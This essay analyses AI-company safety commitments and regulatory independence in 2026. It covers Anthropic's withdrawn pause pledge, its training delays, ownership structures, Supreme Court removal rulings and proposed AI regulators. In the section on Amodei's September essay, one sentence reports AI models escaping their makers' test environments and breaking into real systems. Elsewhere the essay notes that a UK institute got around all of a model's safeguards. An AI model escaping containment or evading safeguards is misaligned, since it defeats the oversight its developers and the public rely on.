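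Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

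This is the rivalry explanation for boom-time loosening, applied to a company instead of a country.

In November 2026, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. The commenter assumed an 80 percent chance that things go well if the most careful company builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if any other company does. Under these assumptions, the chance drops to 60 percent if the careful company stops alone.

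The calculation changes if a pause might persuade others to slow down. Assume that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 95 percent, a figure invented for illustration, and let q be the probability that rivals follow. Stopping then gives

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q),

which is better than 0.80 only if q is above about 57 percent. If the company overrates its own carefulness, and its true figure is 70 percent, then q need only be above 29 percent. The case for withdrawing the promise depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that impartially.

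In return, version 3.0 requires the company to publish roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and risk reports covering all its deployed models. Outside reviewers will examine some of the reports. In April the company stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred this flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", meaning being bound by a commitment made in advance.

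A reasonable argument for replacing the old trigger is that a rule to stop all training once a line is crossed works badly if nobody can tell where the line is. But uncertainty can also justify stopping earlier, as Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 showed in 2025, when doubt about the model's abilities led the company to require more safeguards. Anthropic removed its strongest rule in 2026, just after similar doubt arose.

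In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting AI companies' safety promises altogether. He asked why anyone else would make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in *TIME* that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm.

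The investment boom is a more likely explanation for this loosening than a change of government, which can't explain it directly because the same chief executive, Dario Amodei, had approved the original promise. The boom paid for rivals' faster progress and made falling behind more damaging. Federal hostility to AI rules probably contributed, since Anthropic could no longer expect a law binding all AI companies. California's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks may also have made an ambitious promise riskier to leave in place, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

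That same week, however, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A flat ban on a particular use may be easier to keep than a threshold, because the company doesn't have to measure anything before applying it.

### A pause without a promise

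By September, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer. The Nasdaq was still rising toward its October record, so falling share prices didn't prompt his change of position. Models had also escaped their makers' test environments over the summer and in some cases broken into real systems.

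On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors in a stock market filing that it based the decision on models it expected to build, not those it already had. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Unlike banking's capital triggers, this one fired early because Anthropic was willing to act on a forecast.

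On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the withdrawn pause commitment (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers agreed that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings, but they included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they didn't agree on what it should do instead.

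On November 30 Amodei announced three restraints in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026):

- Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

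The hold on releases is closest to the original if-then idea, because Anthropic found that a safeguard was too weak for the models it was about to sell and held them back. Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The six-week delay was more discretionary. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

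He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects the delay to have little effect on when dangerous abilities arrive. Its model, discussed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

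Both assessments can be right, because a company can lose weeks of sales from a late product without losing much research time. But the extra time for safety work then comes mostly from reassigning staff rather than from the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These reassignments may be the most valuable part of the announcement, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

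The 14-day wait would have more effect if it stayed in place. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for the whole industry, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

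Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude remained once self-improvement took off, as he assumed for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real, suspecting that Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious scandal and that an employee would probably expose it.

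Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the delay. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much, but rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the same weekend, so the rise may have had nothing to do with safety. Still, the shares did not fall, which is some evidence that a listed company can show restraint without losing market value, though only for a short delay by a company that investors already admired.

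Anthropic can lift the restraints as easily as it imposed them. An October roadmap set January 15, 2027 as the date for a new policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). By then the six weeks will be over, and the policy's text will show whether the company has committed to any future delay.

### Can ownership protect a promise?

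A company's owners can affect whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but its new shareholders have almost no power to demand that it move faster. Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share, which the seven co-founders control through a holding company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The co-founders lose this power only if fewer than three of them remain there for 90 days.

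The trust protects the founders' judgment from shareholders, but it does not stop the founders from breaking a promise. It already existed in February, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and outside investors did not need to force the change. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which weakens their financial motive to hurry, but the argument about rivals would apply even if they owned no shares.

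The trust has since gained some influence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and committed to briefing it regularly. Trustees who learn that a model is dangerous could replace directors who ignore the danger, but they cannot directly stop a release, and the terms of the trust can change.

OpenAI shows how legal control can fail in a boom. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Employees had expected to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, so they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Money was only part of the cause, because many employees were also loyal to Altman and the board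 explained its decision badly.

OpenAI then set out to restructure. Investors wanted an end to the cap on their profits, and SoftBank could have cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI first proposed to take control away from the nonprofit, but it dropped that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model.

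Investors gained financially, but state officials preserved the foundation's control of OpenAI. The foundation's rights now rest partly on commitments to two attorneys general, who can enforce them in court. OpenAI's safety framework has no such protection, and the company's leaders can still rewrite it. Google DeepMind has less independence than either company. It spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

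METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, but no legal power. When Amodei proposed this in September, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to comparing such evaluators to bank supervisors, who he said matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. He also noted that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay the share sale.

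Amodei now accepts much of this. His November essay calls for laws that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and for government power to block dangerous releases and training runs. According to CyberScoop, he suggests that the federal testing office, the former CAISI, could decide when a pause is warranted. That would move the decision from companies that profit from a release to a small office with little independence from the White House.

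## Have independent agencies held up in booms?

Amodei would trust the federal testing office to decide on pauses, but the administration can replace its head at any time and Congress sets its budget every year. Congress has tried to shield other regulators from one or both of these pressures. Under removal protection, a president can dismiss an agency's heads only for a serious failing, such as neglect of duty, and not over policy. Under self-funding, an agency pays its costs from fees or earnings without a yearly vote in Congress. Agencies with both protections were not clearly stricter in past US booms than agencies with neither. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out removal protection for almost any new federal regulator, which would include one for AI.

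### Protected and unprotected agencies

Removal protection limits a president's influence over a regulator, and self-funding limits the influence of Congress. An agency can have one without the other.

| Agency and period | Removal protection | Self-funding | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 2001–2007 | Yes | Yes | One rule on abusive mortgages in 2001, then none until 2008 |
| SEC, 1995–2000 | Yes | No | Fell behind on reviews, but adopted two stricter rules |
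| OCC, 2003–2004 | No | Yes | Exempted national banks from state lending laws |
| Supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2003–2006 | No | No | Made both companies hold extra capital |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2011–2017 | Yes | Yes | Wrote mortgage rules and won about $12 billion for consumers |

During the housing boom, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was closer to being the toughest supervisor, and the Federal Reserve closer to the weakest. If these protections made regulators strict, the reverse should have happened. Fannie and Freddie paid for the office, but Congress decided each year how much it could spend. Its director, Armando Falcon, had a five-year term but no protection from dismissal.

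In February 2003, Falcon, whose office regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, published a report warning that trouble at either company could spread through the financial system. As the report came out, the White House announced that it would replace him. Freddie Mac's accounting scandal broke that June, the nomination of his successor lapsed, and Falcon stayed until 2005. In 2004 his office found serious accounting violations at Fannie Mae, and a Senate committee voted to withhold $10 million from the office until it had a new director. The office still made both companies hold 30 percent more capital than the legal minimum.

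The scandals probably explain this strictness better than Falcon's courage does. Congress had set the minimum at only 2.5 percent of the assets on the companies' books, so even the higher requirement was low. It didn't save the companies, and the government had to take both over in September 2008.

The Fed faced no such threats. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into the mortgage companies that banking groups owned. Greenspan thought that checking so many small lenders would take a huge effort and might reduce the supply of credit to subprime borrowers. No president was about to dismiss him for acting, and Congress could not cut his budget, so the Fed's independence protected a judgment that was wrong.

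The SEC's record is better evidence that a missing protection matters. In 2000, it tried to stop auditors from selling consulting to their clients. Levitt described threats made through the agency's budget bill, where it had no protection, and he settled for a weaker rule. A self-funded SEC might have held out longer. However, Brooksley Born's experience suggests a limit to such protections, because the administration and Congress could move the derivatives market out of her agency's reach without touching her job or her budget.

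The source of an agency's money also matters. The Fed earns interest on the bonds it holds, so a bank can't reduce the Fed's income by leaving its supervision. The OCC, however, lost a bank's fees whenever the bank switched to another charter.

### Evidence from 98 countries

A handful of American agencies is too few to separate the effect of independence from the effects of their other differences. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2025) compares 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. The researchers scored each country's law on how officials appoint and remove the head of the bank supervisor, whether the supervisor is separate from the government, whether it can write technical rules itself, and whether politicians approve its budget.

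They then looked at non-performing loans, which borrowers have stopped repaying, at individual banks. After adjusting for economic growth, credit growth and other differences, they found that the share of these loans was 0.4 percentage points lower for each one-unit rise in the index. Sowerbutts (2025), in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, reports that the benefit appeared in rich and emerging economies and at large and small banks, including politically connected ones. It was larger where the central bank also supervised banks.

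Müller found that central bank independence did nothing to stop regulators from being lenient before elections. Fraccaroli and colleagues likewise found no link between bad loans and a standard measure of central bank independence. But in about a third of countries the central bank does not supervise banks, and elsewhere it may have less freedom as a supervisor than it has over interest rates. Müller may therefore have found no effect because the measure missed independence in bank supervision.

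Bad loans are hard to use as a measure of oversight during a boom, because lax and strict supervisors can report similar figures until the bust. Bad loans rose less in crises where supervisors were more independent, which suggests sounder lending beforehand or a quicker response, but Sowerbutts calls this result less robust. Systemic crises were too rare for the researchers to test whether independence prevents them. The index also measures independence in law rather than in practice, and governments that make their supervisors independent may be better run in other ways.

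None of this contradicts what happened at the Fed, because an average benefit of a fraction of a percentage point still allows an independent supervisor to be badly wrong. Fraccaroli, in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, explores a different defense, sharing bank supervision between two institutions, since capturing two costs the industry more than capturing one. Prompt corrective action works similarly when it requires the FDIC's consent to keep a failing bank open.

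### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) both protections in 2010, partly in response to the failures of the previous decade. The bureau had a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Each quarter the director asked the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau reasonably needed. The yearly total was capped at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

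The Supreme Court struck down the bureau director's protection from removal in 2020, and did the same in 2021 for the head of the agency that had replaced Falcon's office, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. President Biden used the new power to dismiss the director on his first day in office, pushing out one who had eased enforcement. President Trump dismissed Biden's director in February 2025. The power to dismiss an agency's head can therefore tighten oversight as well as loosen it.

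The funding survived a legal challenge in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that Congress may fund an agency this way as long as a law identifies the source of the money and its purpose. Senate Republicans then wanted to reduce the cap to zero in their 2025 budget bill, but the Senate's rules adviser found that this broke the limits on bills that can pass by a simple majority. The version that became law on July 4, 2025 lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent, or from about $823 million to $446 million a year.

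The boom is a weak explanation for the cut, although share prices were near a record that week. Republicans had opposed the bureau since its creation, and they now controlled both houses of Congress and the White House. The episode does show how much self-funding protects an agency. An agency on a yearly budget loses its funding if Congress does nothing, but the CFPB's opponents had to pass a law to cut its funding, which took them 15 years.

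The bureau's own leadership did more damage than the cap. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, also the White House budget chief, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the administration tried to cut the staff from about 1,700 to about 200, and employees' unions went to court. In November the Justice Department argued that the Fed could not legally pay the bureau at all, because the law allowed payments only from the Fed's "combined earnings" and the Fed had been losing money. A federal judge rejected that argument on December 30, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million.

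So the two protections depend on each other. Self-funding is of little use to an agency whose head doesn't want the money, and without removal protection a president can appoint such a head immediately. An earlier acting director requested no funding for one quarter of 2018, when removal protection still existed, but only after the previous director resigned voluntarily.

### The Supreme Court rulings of June 2026

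In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. His letter cited his administration's priorities, not misconduct. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for him and overturned a 1935 precedent. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. An agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

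That covers nearly everything a regulator does. The ruling strictly concerned the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections that are now on weak legal ground. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the three dissenting justices named the regulators of nuclear power, energy markets and consumer products among those exposed.

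In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by 5 votes to 4, the Court kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her for allegedly making false statements on mortgage documents, which she denied. The Court held that she was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also held that the Fed's governors may have removal protection because the country has a long tradition of keeping control of money away from politicians. The president can try to dismiss her again with proper notice.

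The tradition behind the Fed's exemption concerns monetary policy, but the Fed also writes rules for banks and punishes them, powers that look much like the FTC's. The dissenters in *Slaughter* complained that the majority had not explained how closely the Fed must resemble its historical forerunners to keep its exemption. An AI regulator could not claim a comparable tradition.

Governors' protection from removal had not kept the Fed's supervision steady. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, gave up that role in early 2025 to avoid a legal fight over whether the new president could demote him, though he remained a governor. His successor, Michelle Bowman, announced that October that the board's supervision staff would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Share prices were close to a record, but as with crypto enforcement, the change of leadership explains the timing better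 than the boom does.

Supporters of *Slaughter* argue that it makes regulation more accountable, because voters can punish a president for bad regulation but not a commissioner. That argument has some force for AI, since most voters want more caution than the government has shown. But the law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between presidents (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). In a boom, those swings may favor weaker oversight, because a president gains from rapid growth while in office and can leave much of the risk to a successor.

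### What Congress can still use

Self-funding remains lawful, and Congress can still control how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that includes members of the minority party. Both ideas could backfire, because a president who dismisses enough commissioners can leave an agency unable to act, which suits an industry that wants no new rules. It would be better to let a simple majority tighten a rule but require a larger majority to relax it. Vacant seats would also have to count as votes against relaxing the rule, because presidents can leave the minority's seats empty.

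Congress can also write duties that a court will enforce. Federal law lets people sue an agency for failing to take a required action, but since 1985 courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to bring a case. A law that requires the government to test every model above a set size within 60 days is therefore much stronger than one that only allows it to. Finding someone who can sue is difficult, however, because a plaintiff must show an injury, and an untested AI model may not have harmed anyone yet.

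Neither ruling applies to the states. The voters who created California's privacy agency in 2020 gave it an unusual protection, a guaranteed $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The agency nonetheless narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions in May 2025, after Governor Newsom and technology companies warned about the cost. The guarantee doesn't stop the officials who appoint the agency's board members from removing them, but the members may simply have found the objections convincing.

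Regulators abroad are not formally independent either. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Their advantage is that the US president cannot dismiss their staff. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a way around all its safeguards and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Since June, the American testing office has been under orders not to publish such findings. But the UK and the EU have also softened their plans for AI rules while the US was pressing them to.

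### An industry-funded regulator

The most popular idea for insulating AI oversight is a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The industry pays for FINRA, and the SEC approves its rules and reviews its decisions. A writer for Lawfare, a legal affairs site, proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google endorsed the structure in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a board of independent technical experts to review models. Industry would pay for the staff and computing power, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

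Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to that report, as relayed by Fortune (2026), the SEC would oversee the new body, while Gadinis wrote in September that the body would report to a Treasury official. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order might not have been enough anyway, because the SEC's power over self-regulators comes from securities laws. Forcing AI developers to join would probably take an act of Congress.

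The strongest reason to copy FINRA is its industry funding. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that such funding would let a similar body for AI pay market wages, free of government salary limits. That would address the problem Bond and Glode describe, in which a boom draws the best staff out of an agency with a fixed budget. A charge of one cent on every $100 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026 would raise $74 million, more than seven times the federal testing office's budget. Revenue from the charge would also grow with the boom.

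The other attraction of a private body is speed, since it could change a testing method in weeks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that AI develops too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that courts have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules.

Critics from opposite political sides doubt that a self-regulatory body would stay strict. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but thinks they cannot replace public oversight. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) recounts that self-regulation of brokers fell short, so Congress gave the SEC much more control over it in 1975. Cato worries that a private regulator gradually becomes a federal one.

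The dot-com boom provides evidence for both sides. In August 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, a private self-regulator, for failing to police Nasdaq dealers who had kept their trading margins wide at investors' expense. The self-regulator had been too close to its members. But oversight still tightened during the boom because the SEC, a public agency, supervised the self-regulator, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

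After *Slaughter*, that public agency answers to the president. Courts are also wary of private bodies that use government power without close supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI oversight body would need a strong federal supervisor to be lawful, and a president could control it through that supervisor.

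After Enron, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and funded it with a levy on listed companies. The levy kept the board out of Congress's yearly budget but did not protect it from the SEC, which oversees it. In July 2025 the board's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new leadership, and the SEC later approved a smaller budget for the board for 2026.

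Gadinis, a law professor, proposes a private standards board with full-time members and separate auditors, modeled on the board that writes international accounting rules. Public authorities' only power over it would be to veto appointments. That would distance the board from the president, but accounting boards have also given in to political pressure. The American one, which Gadinis describes as the same design, backed down on stock options in the 1990s when the Senate and technology companies objected. The international one hurriedly relaxed its rules on valuing assets in October 2008 under pressure from the European Commission. A board without government power also depends on others to enforce its standards.

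### An office in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act would put AI security under a new under secretary of commerce, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days.

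An office inside an existing department can start sooner than a new agency and can draw on the staff who already test models. But it would have neither protection from removal nor independent funding, because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will and Commerce offices normally depend on yearly budgets. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can limit the removal of officials whom a department head appoints, but an official who writes binding rules for a whole industry may be too powerful to qualify.

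*The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for creating this post in a single line of its definitions while giving it a long list of duties. A fuller description would help, since a future secretary could leave a thinly defined office almost unstaffed. The 180-day deadlines are the bill's best safeguard because a court can enforce them, but agencies can still miss deadlines. Regulators were still writing Dodd-Frank's rules more than five years after it passed.

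### A new expert agency

A separate agency could concentrate scarce experts in one place and license the most dangerous models, as Sam Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet department exists. Gadinis favors an office that could block a release. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been more cautious but said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). That same day, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

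The closest existing model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and which Congress designed to be independent. Reactor owners pay nearly all its costs, but Congress sets its budget. In May 2025, as AI data centers were raising demand for electricity, Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a cause. The order wasn't necessarily reckless, since both parties had backed a 2024 law to encourage faster licensing. But the AI boom gave the president a reason to hurry a safety regulator, and neither its expertise nor its legal protection stopped him from removing a commissioner.

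Critics also fear the opposite abuse, that a president who controls licenses could deny one to a company that displeases the White House. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that easy to imagine, and it explains why some companies want rules but are wary of a regulator. Clear legal criteria and a right to a court hearing, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would limit this abuse but do less against leniency, because a company that gets its license too easily has no reason to sue.

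### New York's office

New York is creating its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and charges them for the cost. The amended RAISE Act appears to fund the office the same way, by dividing its cost among the large developers. That could keep the office's funding in proportion to its work and let it grow with the industry. Developers would also find the office harder to escape than banks found the OCC, because the act applies to companies whose models reach New Yorkers, wherever they are based.

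The protection is partial because New York's legislature must still approve what the department spends, much as Congress did for the supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The governor, who insisted on weakening the act before signing it, can also dismiss the head of the department at will. The office won't be independent of the state government, but it will be independent of Washington, which matters most while the federal government is loosening its own rules. The state's next budget, due by April 1, 2027, will determine how many people the office can hire.
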